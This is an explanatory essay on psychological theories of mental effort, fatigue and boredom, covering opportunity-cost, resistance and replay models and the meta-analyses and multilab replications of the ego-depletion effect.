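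They also describe a more specific prediction, that if effort comes from keeping a mechanism occupied, keeping it on the same thing for longer should take more effort. When people choose between memory tasks, they do prefer replacing the items in memory often to holding the same ones for longer. This gives some support to the idea of an occupied resource, though a by-product theory could also explain it if holding something in memory requires neurons to keep firing.

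### Why not fuel?

Kurzban has a more fundamental objection to fuel theories than the failure of the glucose experiments. According to the forum post, he argued in an earlier book that such theories don't fit with the fact that the brain is an information-processing system. The post compares the brain to a computer. When a computer pauses a backup to open a file, we explain this by the instructions that set its priorities. Both jobs need electricity, so electricity doesn't explain the switch.

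Someone who stops proofreading to ring a friend is still using their brain, and the conversation may well be demanding. Even if researchers could measure how much of some mental resource that person had left, they would still need to know how the brain ranks the two activities to explain why someone gives up proofreading but carries on talking.

This is a good argument against theories that leave out the decision, but it doesn't show that physical limits are irrelevant to the decision. A laptop slows its processor when it gets too hot, and a phone with a low battery stops updating apps in the background. Both machines follow instructions that depend on a physical measurement. The proposal that glutamate or some other by-product weighs against exerting cognitive control has the same structure, so calling the brain an information processor does not refute it.

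### Can a task be boring in itself?

Charney objects in *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, one of the original commentaries, that no task could be boring in itself if its only cost were the value of what it displaces. Two experiments might each last three hours and pay the same, but one involves watching the second hand of a clock and reporting its position whenever a signal appears, while the other involves piloting a spacecraft through a virtual world. Almost everyone would choose the spacecraft, even though both experiments take up the same afternoon.

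Kurzban and colleagues can answer this example by counting enjoyment as part of a task's value. Suppose flying the spacecraft is worth 14 points an hour, watching the clock is worth 2, and the best alternative to either is worth 10. Flying is then worth 4 points more than the alternative and watching the clock is worth 8 points less, so watching the clock should feel far more effortful. Charney notes that Kurzban and colleagues give examples only of external rewards, such as payment, but the model would work just as well with internal ones.

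Charney's second example is harder to answer. Amy loves chess and can play for hours without tiring. Peter hates it, and when Amy insists on a game he usually forfeits after ten minutes. Peter would rather be doing almost anything else, but Charney argues that this is because chess bores him, so boredom determines the opportunity costs rather than the reverse.

A defender of the model could say that chess bores Peter because it has little value for him, since he plays badly, usually loses and learns little. In that case, he should become less bored if a good teacher helps him improve and he begins to win. But if he would still be bored while winning and learning, the model can explain why he wants to stop, given that he dislikes chess, but not why he dislikes it.

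Charney also traces many laboratory fatigue tasks to the work of British radar operators during the Second World War, who had to watch screens for long periods to spot surfaced enemy submarines. The job wasn't considered strenuous, but the operators could not stay accurate. Psychologists later designed vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals, to reproduce the operators' fatigue and boredom.

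The radar operators are a difficult case for Kurzban and colleagues' model. People could die if an operator missed a submarine, so it is hard to believe that daydreaming was worth more than watching the screen. The model could still hold if the mind estimates the value of watching from what usually happens, which is nothing. But fatigue would then be a signal based on a crude estimate that can be badly wrong when rare events matter most.

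### Why would the cost keep rising?

Proofreading lost value for Maya because she fixed the important mistakes first. Many tiring tasks don't lose value this way. Arai's last multiplication problem, for example, was presumably about as useful as her first. In another of the commentaries, Daniel Cohen and Lauren Saling ask why the opportunity cost of a repeated task should reliably rise.

Kurzban and colleagues suggest that people have a bias towards trying new things, which stops them from spending too long on a task whose value they have overestimated. Cohen and Saling reply that people could just as easily overestimate the alternatives. It also doesn't help to say that people have already spent a lot of time on the task, since that time is gone whatever they do next. Cohen and Saling conclude that the model uses rising opportunity costs to explain why tasks get harder, but doesn't explain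 why those costs rise.

The best reply may be that information about the alternatives goes out of date. Someone who checked their inbox an hour ago knows less about what is in it than someone who checked a minute ago, so checking again becomes more valuable the longer they work. But then a quick check should remove most of the fatigue. Recovery is often much slower, so outdated information can't be the whole explanation.

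Cohen and Saling also question why people should feel effort before the switching point. A voter who thinks one candidate is the best should fully support that candidate, even while gradually warming to a rival, and change sides only when the rival becomes the favourite. By the same logic, Maya should proofread happily for 75 minutes and then stop.

Kurzban and colleagues reply that people can divide their attention, so the best plan may be to do sums while daydreaming a little. Cohen and Saling object that many activities can't be combined and that, according to the model, someone who had already found the best mixture would still feel effort. A better defence is that people are uncertain about the values of their options and need time to change course. A shopkeeper whose sales are falling should start looking at other premises before the shop makes a loss. A feeling that strengthens gradually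 could likewise lead people to consider their alternatives before they need them.

### How motivation and attention shift

Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel agreed with Kurzban and colleagues that fatigue probably isn't caused by a shortage of fuel, but argued in their commentary that the opportunity-cost model is better at explaining why fatigue exists than how it works. Similarly, knowing that hunger evolved to make animals eat is useful, but it doesn't explain how skipping a meal makes someone notice food more.

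*What Is Ego Depletion?* (2012) proposed an account called the process model. According to this model, after people exert self-control, their motivation shifts from what they ought to do towards what they would enjoy. Their attention also shifts, from signs that they need to control themselves to signs of a possible reward. After a day of difficult meetings, someone on a diet may want cake more than they did in the morning, notice it sooner, and take longer to remember the diet.

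The two models are compatible. A rising estimate of opportunity cost could cause the shifts in motivation and attention, and those shifts could be how people move on to something else. Each model also explains something the other doesn't. For example, the process model by itself doesn't explain why working hard should make people favour enjoyment afterwards.

Still, Inzlicht and Schmeichel are right that an important part of the mechanism is missing. Maya could ring a friend, bake bread or learn Danish instead of proofreading, but she can't evaluate every possible alternative while she works. Perhaps her mind uses a shortcut, such as how rewarding life has been recently, to estimate what her time is worth. If so, people should tire faster in generally rewarding surroundings, even when they have no particular alternative in mind.

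### The book and the hill

The neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and the philosopher Richard Holton argue in *When do we experience effort?* that theories like Kurzban's use "cost" in two incompatible ways. Suppose you are reading a difficult book for your book club. Reading is worth 10 and watching television is worth 5, but reading feels effortful. Half an hour later the book has become gripping, and reading is worth 15. Television is still worth 5, yet reading no longer feels effortful. Effort here seems to depend on how much more reading is worth than television, a difference that has grown from 5 to 10.

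Suppose you are cycling up a steep hill to a party. The party is worth 10 to you and the climb costs 5. Halfway up, you hear that Beyoncé is there, which raises the party's value to 1,000. If effort depended on the gap between benefits and costs, the climb should now feel effortless, but your legs still ache and you are still panting. In this case, effort seems to depend on the cost of the climb, whatever the party is worth.

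A defender of the opportunity-cost model could reply that it is a theory of mental effort, whereas cycling uses muscles, which burn fuel. But mental tasks can also be hard when they are clearly worth doing. If someone offered you €1,000 to multiply two four-digit numbers in your head, you would gladly accept, and the multiplication would still be hard work.

The defender could instead say that effort depends only on the value of the next-best use of your mind. This explains why the multiplication stays effortful, since the €1,000 doesn't make daydreaming less attractive. The book seems to be a counterexample, because television is worth as much as before, but Holton and Holton cite recent evidence that people engaged in a goal pay less attention to the alternatives and feel less tempted by them. If a gripping book makes you stop thinking about television, your estimate of what you are giving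 up may fall. The model would then fit both examples, but it would need another explanation for why fatigue builds up when the alternative stays the same.

Holton and Holton's other main objection is that people feel only some costs as effort. A child might stop watching television to avoid the teacher's anger tomorrow, or stop doing homework to avoid costs such as fatigue and a missed episode. Both activities have costs, but doing homework feels effortful and watching television usually doesn't. Kurzban and colleagues can reply that television hardly occupies the mechanisms of control, so they remain mostly available for other tasks.

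This reply doesn't work for another of the examples, a person in a furious argument with their partner. The person knows that the argument is pointless, that they may be wrong and that they could be spending the time better. Arguing is mentally demanding and the alternatives are clearly better, so the model predicts that continuing will feel effortful, but stopping is what takes effort.

### Effort as resistance

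Holton and Holton propose that we experience effort when we resist a signal that prompts us to act. Hunger prompts us to eat, pain to pull away or keep still, and fatigue to stop what we are doing. An angry person feels effort when they try to restrain themselves because they are resisting their anger, and a cyclist feels effort because they are resisting the tiredness in their legs.

In support, they describe someone who has spent two hours failing to fix a software problem. As the person's frustration builds, continuing takes more effort, until they slam the laptop shut. The person is still frustrated but no longer feels effort, because they have stopped resisting the urge to give up. Similarly, someone with a headache who finishes their errands and sits down at home still has the headache but no longer feels effort.

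The theory risks being circular, because it explains nothing if the only way to identify the relevant signals is to see which ones are effortful to resist. Holton and Holton acknowledge that researchers need to identify the signals independently, and leave this to future work. They also admit that some cases don't fit the theory neatly. For example, a person doing the Stroop task resists a fleeting urge to name the wrong colour, which can be effortful without involving much emotion.

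Holton and Holton offer a rival theory of effort but leave the cause of fatigue open. In their theory, fatigue is one of the signals that people resist, and it could come from glutamate, a comparison with better alternatives, or both. The philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez has suggested combining the two theories. In his version, effort is the feeling of resisting an impulse to stop, and the impulse is stronger when the estimated cost is higher. Holton and Holton reject this because it is still ambiguous about cost.

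The distinction between fatigue and effort creates a further problem for Kurzban and colleagues. People can still feel tired long after they have stopped a task, when there is no longer anything to switch away from. If fatigue reflects the opportunity cost of continuing with a task, it should disappear when the task ends, as effort does.

### When nothing better is on offer

Fatigue can keep healthy people from things they enjoy, as it does people with burnout or depression. After a long day's work, a keen chess player may turn down a game and stare at the wall instead.

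Part of the answer is that the model doesn't cover all tiredness. *Feeling the force* explains that the theory separates fatigue caused by things like lack of sleep from the motivational fatigue that follows mental effort, and aims to explain only the latter. But the chess player may have slept well, so this distinction may not account for their tiredness.

Kurzban and colleagues can also point out that people can daydream anywhere, so doing sums has an opportunity cost even in an empty room, though it should be lower than in a room with a television. This explains why people can get tired in dull surroundings, but not why the chess player would have welcomed a game at nine in the morning and refuses one at six in the evening, since daydreaming was possible at both times.

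A more promising reply is that rest is valuable and becomes more valuable as people work. Suppose a game of chess is always worth 12 points to the player, while resting is worth 3 in the morning and 15 after a day's work. The player is then right to refuse a game in the evening, and their fatigue signals that resting is now the best use of their time. The fatigue would also make sense after the work ends, because the player still needs the rest.

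The model then needs a reason why rest gains value. If rest gains value because the brain needs time to clear glutamate or restore its energy, the opportunity-cost theory has become a physical theory with a decision added. It remains a separate theory only if rest has a use other than repair. Agrawal and colleagues have proposed such a use, offline replay, in which the brain goes back over past experience during rest to improve later decisions.

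## A mathematical model of the value of rest

Agrawal and colleagues propose that tired people give up offline replay when they continue a task, and that the value of this replay changes as they get to know the task. They treat boredom separately, as a signal that other activities may be worth exploring.

### Learning while standing still

The idea comes partly from research on rats. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire when the animal is in a particular place. When the rat rests or sleeps, the same neurons often fire in sequence, as if the rat were running along a route. They rarely do this while the rat is running, probably because they can only represent one place at a time. The rat has to stop to replay a route, so replay has an opportunity cost. Researchers have begun to find something similar in resting people.

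Replay can be useful even though it brings no new information. Someone who knows all the rules of chess can still get better by working out where different moves lead. Similarly, a rat that has found food at the end of a corridor can work out which earlier turns are worth taking.

To compare replay with acting, Agrawal and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science about learning from rewards. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent (a rat, a person or a program) can expect from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by the discount factor, g. If g is 0.9, a reward of 10 points is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

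### When is it worth stopping to think?

Suppose Leo, a new courier, reaches a fork in the road. Turning right would bring him 12 points of future reward and turning left would bring him 8, but he hasn't worked this out, so he picks each direction half the time. Acting now is worth 10 points on average. If he first replayed earlier deliveries in his mind, he would turn right nine times out of ten, which is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8 = 11.6 points on average. The gain from replay is 11.6 − 10 = 1.6 points.

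How much this matters also depends on need, the expected number of times Leo will visit the fork, with later visits discounted. A visit now counts as 1, while a visit to a similar fork 20 steps away counts as 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The expected benefit of a replay step (EVB) is gain times need, which is 1.6 for the fork in front of him and about 0.19 for the distant one.

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw had worked out this part in 2018 to explain which memories animals replay. To explain when an agent should stop and replay them, the newer model subtracts the cost of the delay:

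net value of replay = g^t × EVB − (1 − g^t) × V

Here V is the value of acting now and t is the time one replay step takes compared with one action. The first term is the benefit, slightly reduced because Leo has to wait for it. The second is what he loses by putting off everything else.

| Time per replay step (t) | EVB needed to make replay worthwhile | Net value for the fork ahead | Net value for the distant fork |
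|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.042 | +1.55 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 1.11 | +0.44 | −0.82 |

Leo should think only about the fork ahead if replay is as slow as acting, but about both if it takes 4 per cent as long. The 4 per cent figure is realistic for rats, which run at about 40 centimetres a second but replay routes at about 1,000. Agrawal and colleagues propose that fatigue is how people experience a positive net value, which arises when the most useful thing they could replay is worth more than carrying on.

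### A maze of 54 squares

A simulation tested the equation on an agent in a maze nine squares long and six wide, with one reward in a corner. Before each move, the program calculated the net value of the best available replay step. The agent replayed that step if its net value was above zero and moved otherwise.

On the first trip the agent wandered at random and replayed nothing, because it had not yet found a reward and so had nothing to learn from replay. Over the next few trips it replayed a lot. When this kind of agent finds the reward, it learns only that the last square before the reward is a good place to be. Without replay, this knowledge would spread back towards the start by roughly one square per trip, but replay can spread it along the whole route at once. Eventually the agent had learned the route so well that more replay wasn't worth the delay, and it stopped replaying. Agrawal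 and colleagues identify the middle phase with fatigue and the last with automatic behaviour, like driving a familiar route without thinking.

In a smaller maze, where the shortest route took 5 moves instead of 14, the agent replayed much less because it had fewer choices to work out and soon reached the automatic phase. In the model, hard tasks are more tiring because they take longer to learn, so replay stays valuable for longer.

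The model can also explain why the chess player refuses a game after work. Replaying the day's work may now be more valuable than playing, and the player can't do both at once because both activities use the same mental processes.

### Boredom and the other café

An easy task gives people little to replay but can still make them want to stop. Agrawal and colleagues explain this with the value of information, the extra reward someone can expect because trying an option now will improve later choices. They add this to the option's ordinary value and suggest that boredom is a sign that another option has a higher total.

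The model's example has two options, which we can imagine as cafés. Leo's usual café is always worth 1 point. Another starts at 0, and its value goes up or down by 1 point each day with equal probability. Its average value stays at 0, so he can expect to lose 1 point by trying it. But after two days there is a one in four chance that it has reached 2, in which case he could switch and gain 1 point per lunch. This makes a visit worth about 0.25 points for each later lunch, so he would need more than four later lunches to make up the loss. After 16 days there is a 40 per cent chance that the other café is better, perhaps much better. A visit is then worth about 1.17 points per later lunch, so one later lunch is enough to make up the loss.

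This is a precise version of the reply to Cohen and Saling, which was that information about the alternatives goes out of date. Neither café's average value has changed, but Leo has become less certain about one of them.

Agrawal and colleagues cite three experiments on boredom by Andra Geana and others (2016). In the first, people guessed the next number in a series. There were three versions of the task: the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, were completely random, or appeared on the screen before people had to answer. People were more bored when they were learning less. In the second experiment, people could switch between the versions. They spent the most time on the one with a learnable pattern, although they would have earned more by copying answers off the screen.

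The third experiment varied the alternative activity instead of the task. Everyone did the same gambling task, knowing which activity would come next. Those expecting a more interesting activity rated the gambling as more boring. Because they couldn't switch early, they had little temptation to resist, so this is good evidence for opportunity cost as an explanation of boredom. It doesn't show that fatigue works the same way.

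If fatigue and boredom are separate signals, hard tasks should mainly cause fatigue, and easy, repetitive tasks should mainly cause boredom. But in an experiment by Marina Milyavskaya and others (2019), watching numbers go by, which was meant to be boring, raised people's ratings of fatigue more than a task meant to be effortful. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have confused people, or that bored people's minds wandered and this tired them. Both explanations are possible, but the second makes it harder to predict which tasks should be tiring.

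### A break of less than two minutes

Any theory of rest should explain why some breaks work better than others. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, asked students to watch small ovals flash every 1.2 seconds and press a key if one appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of the usual 20. The students did two blocks of this task, had an interruption of about 1 minute 46 seconds, and then did a third block.

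In a first experiment with 266 students, those who carried on with the ovals during the interruption reacted 70 milliseconds more slowly after it than before. Reactions slowed by 33 milliseconds among those who watched for rare letters instead, and by 18 among those who rested. A second experiment, with 521 students and longer blocks, added two short-term memory tasks, one using letters and the other using the positions of dots. The table shows how performance changed from just before the interruption to just after it. Sensitivity measures how well people could tell the two kinds of oval apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

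| Activity during the interruption | Change in reaction time | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | −12 ms | +0.053 |
| Remembering letters | +4 ms | +0.024 |
| Remembering positions | +18 ms | −0.011 |
| Watching for letters | +25 ms | +0.004 |
| Carrying on with the ovals | +41 ms | −0.043 |

Helton and Russell had predicted that rest would be best, remembering letters second and continuing the task worst, with the other two conditions in between. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, and the results on both measures matched one of them. They concluded that watching the ovals depletes specific mental resources, such as those for attention and spatial memory, which recover only if the break doesn't use them. They object to critics who confuse this idea with a general store of willpower, which they were not defending.

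Agrawal and colleagues explain the same order of results by replay. A break helps if it leaves people free to replay the ovals task, which they can't do while another task is using the same mechanisms. Both theories predict that similar tasks make poor breaks, so the order of the results isn't evidence for one over the other.

Judging by its size, the improvement after the break looks more like partial recovery of something lost than like new learning. Sensitivity averaged 0.900 across all groups in the first block and 0.865 in the second. After their break, those who rested scored 0.913, close to the first-block average. Their reactions averaged 545 milliseconds, still slower than the average of 505 for all students in the first block.

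The replay model also has difficulty explaining the initial decline. An agent without replay learns more slowly but doesn't forget what it knows. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that replay competes with the task until people get a chance to rest, which could explain slower reactions if people start replaying during the task. But it is unclear what people would need to work out through replay about ovals that appear either 20 or 25 millimetres from a cross.

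*Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) also compared rest with continuing the same task and with doing a different, demanding one, and reported benefits from the intervening tasks as well as from rest. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which all mental work draws on one store, but it is compatible with both replay and the depletion of specific resources.

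### Working for sweets

Replay is also supposed to explain why people want some leisure even when work is rewarded. In *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control*, Kool and Botvinick (2014) gave people 40 minutes (not the hour that Agrawal and colleagues mention) to divide between two tasks. Both showed a new face every 1.75 seconds. In the hard task, people pressed a button if the face matched the one three faces earlier, and earned a small fraction of a sweet for every face they saw. In the easy task, which earned them nothing, they pressed it when they saw a child's face, and a tone played whenever one appeared.

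A second session used a method from labour economics. Suppose someone earns 1 sweet a minute and works for 24 minutes. In the next session, the researchers halve the wage but give the person 12 sweets at the start. The person could still work for 24 minutes and end up with 24 sweets, but each minute of leisure now means giving up half a sweet instead of a whole one. People who care about both sweets and leisure should therefore take more leisure.

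They did, with leisure rising by 29 per cent and income falling by 6 per cent. When the researchers doubled the wage and reduced the initial gift in another experiment, leisure fell by 13 per cent and income rose by 9 per cent. The main analysis excluded 11 of the 33 participants in the first experiment, who had spent more than 95 per cent of their time on the hard task.

One explanation is that people rested whenever they ran low on some resource. Kool and Botvinick tested this by having people divide up a 20-minute session in advance, after only a few minutes' practice. Changes in the wage had similar effects, so people's exhaustion when they made the choice can't explain them. People may still have planned to avoid exhaustion later, as the conservation theory would predict.

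Kool and Botvinick describe people's preference for a balance of work and leisure but don't claim to explain why leisure is valuable. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in the experiment used leisure for replay. This is hard to believe, because participants knew that their pay depended on time and not accuracy, so getting better at the hard task would not have earned them more sweets. The easy task also kept showing them faces that they had to look at, which should have interfered with replaying the hard one.

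Another problem with the equation is that if replay only improves performance on the task at hand, a lower wage should make little difference to whether people rest. Halving the reward for that task halves both EVB and V, so the net value of replay gets smaller but doesn't change sign. The model fits better if people thought about other parts of their lives during the easy task, because the value of doing that wouldn't fall with the wage. But that would be hard to distinguish from the daydreaming in Kurzban's original theory.

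### Do people stop tiring once they have learned a task?

The model's most distinctive prediction is that a task that demands cognitive control should become much less tiring once people have learned it well enough to do it automatically. In the day-long experiment Pessiglione described, people had trained beforehand, yet those doing hard tasks still became more impulsive. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the hard memory task never becomes automatic, whereas the easy one does.

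That is probably true, but a task can require control without giving people anything more to learn. The letters come in an essentially random order, so replaying earlier letters can't help with later ones. Replay might improve a person's strategy, but accuracy stayed level all day, which gives no sign of improving strategies. If there was little left to gain, the net value of replay should have been negative and people should not have become more tired.

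In an extension of the model, fatigue can continue after learning. Agrawal and colleagues put an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 at one end and 5 at the other, and reshuffled the rewards every five trips. The agent never stopped replaying, because it had to keep planning routes back to the end it hadn't visited recently. Work that keeps changing could therefore stay tiring for an expert. But this doesn't explain fatigue from a memory task whose rules stay the same all day.

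A proper test of the replay model would be to train people on a demanding task for weeks, until they stopped improving, and then measure how much they wanted to rest. *The effect of task switching on cognitive fatigue* (Klevak, Buckholtz and Poldrack, 2025) introduced a suitable measure, the amount of money people will spend on rest after mental exertion. If experts paid as much for rest as beginners, that would count against the replay model. The model also predicts that fatigue should vary within a single attempt at a task, peaking when replay is most useful, such as before an important choice. A theory based on slowly accumulating waste does not predict this.

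### Does rest do useful work?

Replay can explain fatigue only if the brain uses rest to improve later decisions. An agent that couldn't learn from replay, such as a language model with fixed weights, would have no reason to stop to replay experience.

Research since 2021 gives this assumption some support. *Rest to Promote Learning*, a 2024 review, reports that replay is more frequent during rest and that people who replay more tend to improve more. Shearer, Rawson and colleagues (2025), in *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map*, link replay to new connections between things people experienced separately. There is also evidence that animals will give up immediate rewards to learn. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), rats learning a new task passed up quick guessing, which would have earned them more at first, and gained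 more overall, although they learned by working more carefully rather than by resting.

Quiet rest doesn't reliably improve memory, however. *Post-Learning Offline Pauses Support Consolidation Beyond the Mind-Wandering State* (2026) notes that some studies have found strong benefits and others none. It is also unclear whether the brain chooses which memories to replay by their value. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the value of every possible replay would take more work than the replay itself. The brain would therefore need a shortcut. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) suggests that the shortcut is to favour experiences in which the reward was surprising, though novelty and frequency probably matter too. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) instead proposes that replay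 happens because contexts bring back the memories associated with them. If that is right, replay could still be useful, but there would be less reason to think that the brain tracks the value of replay and that we feel the result as fatigue.

The speed of replay is another difficulty. At 25 times the speed of acting, three minutes of continuous replay would cover 75 minutes of work. Real replay comes in short bursts, so it would cover less, but it is still surprising that people can feel tired for most of an hour after the Stroop task.

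None of this evidence tests whether fatigue tracks the value of replay, and Agrawal and colleagues knew of no direct test when they published the model. People with damage to the hippocampus probably do get tired, although nobody seems to have studied this systematically. Their fatigue wouldn't necessarily refute the model, because other parts of the brain may support other kinds of offline learning, or may keep signalling that replay would be valuable after the ability to do it is lost. Preventing people from taking breaks wouldn't distinguish the model from a depletion theory, since both predict that they would get tired.

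Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggest using magnetic or electrical stimulation to disrupt replay while people rest. If rest is valuable because it allows replay, a break without replay should do little to restore performance. If rest works by clearing waste or restoring energy, the break should help about as much as usual, provided the stimulation doesn't interfere with those processes too.

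## Does using self-control impair it afterwards? The replication record

A theory of fatigue should explain results that other researchers can reproduce. Much of the evidence that using self-control impairs it afterwards comes from two-task experiments like the radish experiment, and psychologists have disagreed since the early 2010s about whether those experiments found a real effect.

### 198 published experiments

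Martin Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that he and Nikos Chatzisarantis had trouble producing ego depletion in their own laboratory. Many other laboratories had apparently managed it, so the two decided to combine the published results in a meta-analysis. *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) covered 198 experiments with 10,782 participants. The average effect was d = 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.57 to 0.67.

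A meta-analysis of published experiments can mislead if journals prefer positive results. Suppose 100 laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist, each with 25 people per group. By chance, two or three will find a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. In experiments this small, an effect has to be at least 0.57 standard deviations to count as significant. If only those laboratories publish, readers will see a few experiments that consistently show a large effect.

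Hagger and colleagues considered this problem and calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel out their result. But researchers are probably most likely to abandon experiments that find the opposite of the predicted effect. If the missing experiments average less than zero, far fewer would be enough.

### Why small experiments found larger effects

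Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, reanalysed the same 198 experiments after failing to produce ego depletion themselves. They first noticed that too many of the experiments had reached statistical significance. Even if the true effect were 0.62, only about 55 per cent of experiments this size should have done so, or 109 of the 198, but 151 did.

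They also found that smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small experiments get published only when they find something big. To correct for this, they fitted a line to the results:

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

SE is the standard error, which measures how imprecise an experiment is and shrinks as more people take part. The intercept, b₀, is the effect we would expect from a perfectly precise experiment. Carter and McCullough estimated b₀ at −0.10 and b₁ at 2.72. A second version, which uses the square of the standard error, gave a b₀ of 0.25 and a b₁ of 4.74. The table shows the effect each version predicts for experiments of different sizes.

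| People per group | Standard error | Predicted d (first version) | Predicted d (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The two versions give nearly the same results for small experiments but different results for large ones. The average experiment in the set had only about 54 participants in total, so there was little data to choose between them.

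In simulations, the first version is accurate when there is no effect but underestimates real effects. Statisticians therefore recommend using the second only when the first gives a result distinguishable from zero. For ego depletion it didn't, so Carter and McCullough concluded that the effect might not exist. The method has done well on antidepressant trials, where it corrected the published average effect from 0.41 to 0.29, close to the 0.31 found in the full set of registered trials. However, Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) points out that the first version gives negative estimates for ego depletion where other methods give positive ones, a pattern that did not appear in any of the simulated sets of studies used to compare the methods.

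### Looking for the missing experiments

Carter, Kofler and colleagues (2015) included unpublished experiments in *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*. Jarrett (2015) reports in *New research challenges the idea that willpower is a "limited resource"* that they searched conference reports for these experiments and accepted only well-established tests of self-control, whereas the 2010 analysis had included darts and purely hypothetical temptations. They collected 118 results, 50 of them unpublished.

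The average effect was 0.43. It fell to 0.24 with a method that adds hypothetical missing experiments until the results are spread symmetrically, and to close to zero with the regression methods. Carter and colleagues concluded that there was very little evidence for ego depletion, at least with the usual laboratory methods. The main exception was standardised academic tests, on which people seemed to do worse after using self-control.

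Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, objected that Carter and colleagues had found 620 experiments and discarded most of them. Ten graduate students had produced 32 of the 50 unpublished results, and Cunningham and Baumeister suspected that some of this work was poor. They also argued that the regression methods were unreliable for the separate analyses of each type of task, since most of these analyses had fewer than 20 results.

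Their best argument is that only 12 of the 49 unpublished results went in the wrong direction, when about half should have if ego depletion didn't exist. This is some evidence of a real effect, though it needn't be a large one. The students' experiments had about 42 participants on average, and with that few, a true effect of 0.2 would put about three quarters of the results in the predicted direction.

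Much the same experiments were compatible with no effect or a moderate one, depending on the bias correction used. *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect* states this problem in its title. To make progress, researchers needed large new experiments with preregistered methods and a commitment to publish whatever the results.

### Twenty-three laboratories, then twelve

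Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised the first of these. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reports how 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people on two computer tasks. In the first, the comparison group responded to every word containing the letter "e", while the others had to hold back if another vowel was close to the "e". In the second, everyone saw three digits and had to identify the odd one out. This is easier when the odd digit matches its position, as in 121, where the 2 is in second place, than when it doesn't, as in 112, where the 2 is in third place.

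The average effect was 0.04, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found significant ego depletion and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction, according to Discover Magazine. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote that the results raised "considerable doubts" about the ego-depletion effect (Medical Xpress, 2016).

Critics replied that the first task had not required much self-control. In the usual version, all participants begin by crossing out every "e" on a page, which forms a habit that a harder rule later makes them override. The 2016 version left out this stage. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says that he suggested several other procedures but that the organisers wanted a quick one that a computer could administer. He points out that laboratories usually pay participants by the half hour, so a session that runs even slightly over half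 an hour costs twice as much.

*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that had produced an effect of 0.48 in an earlier preregistered experiment. Twelve laboratories tested 1,775 people. Participants first did a 256-word Stroop task aloud. In one group, three quarters of the words didn't match the ink, while in the comparison group all of them matched. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other. People who can't stop themselves from looking at the flash are likely to miss the letter.

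The people who had done the harder Stroop task made slightly more errors (d = 0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.19) and were slower by a similar amount. They also said they felt more tired (d = 0.26). The researchers didn't ask about boredom. Reading out 256 matching colour words is dull, and if boredom made the comparison group careless, it could have hidden part of the effect.

### Letting the specialists choose

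In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people across 36 laboratories. They tried to prevent arguments about the tasks by asking specialists in ego depletion to suggest them. The participating laboratories then rated how well each task would work. Analysts with little or no previous connection to the topic ran the main statistical tests before Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data.

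Twenty of the laboratories used the letter task on paper. Everyone spent seven minutes crossing out every "e", which built the habit that was missing in 2016. For the next eight minutes the comparison group kept doing this, while the others had to check whether there was a vowel before or after each "e" to decide whether to cross it out. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to trace three figures, two of which were impossible. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, either freely or without using the letters "a" or "n". They then estimated things such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

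The average effect was 0.06, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.14. People who had done the harder letter task worked on the figures for more than 16 minutes, and gave up 27 seconds sooner than people who had done the easier one. In the 1998 radish experiment, the gap was more than ten minutes.

The results were also about four times as likely if ego depletion doesn't exist as if its effect size is around 0.3. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore be about 80 per cent confident that it doesn't exist. But the results are much weaker evidence against a very small effect. Vohs and colleagues estimated that, if there is an effect, its size is probably about 0.08.

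The exclusion rules removed 30 per cent of the participants, far more than the researchers expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. This analysis was not planned, but it may be fairer in one respect. The rules excluded people who used forbidden letters in their stories, and only the group with the harder task had forbidden letters. Removing these people may have left that group unusually capable or conscientious compared with the other.

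Easy first tasks alone don't explain the failure. People found writing without the letters "a" and "n" far more effortful than writing freely (d = 3.09), while the two versions of the letter task differed much less in effort (d = 0.46). If only effort mattered, the writing task should have caused more ego depletion. Its effect was 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the letter task, though the difference could be chance. The letter task lasted longer, so duration may matter more than difficulty.

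The average effect across the three projects from 2016 and 2021, weighted by precision, is about 0.07, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.12. The best guess is therefore a small effect rather than zero. With an effect this size, a random person from the comparison group would outscore a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100.

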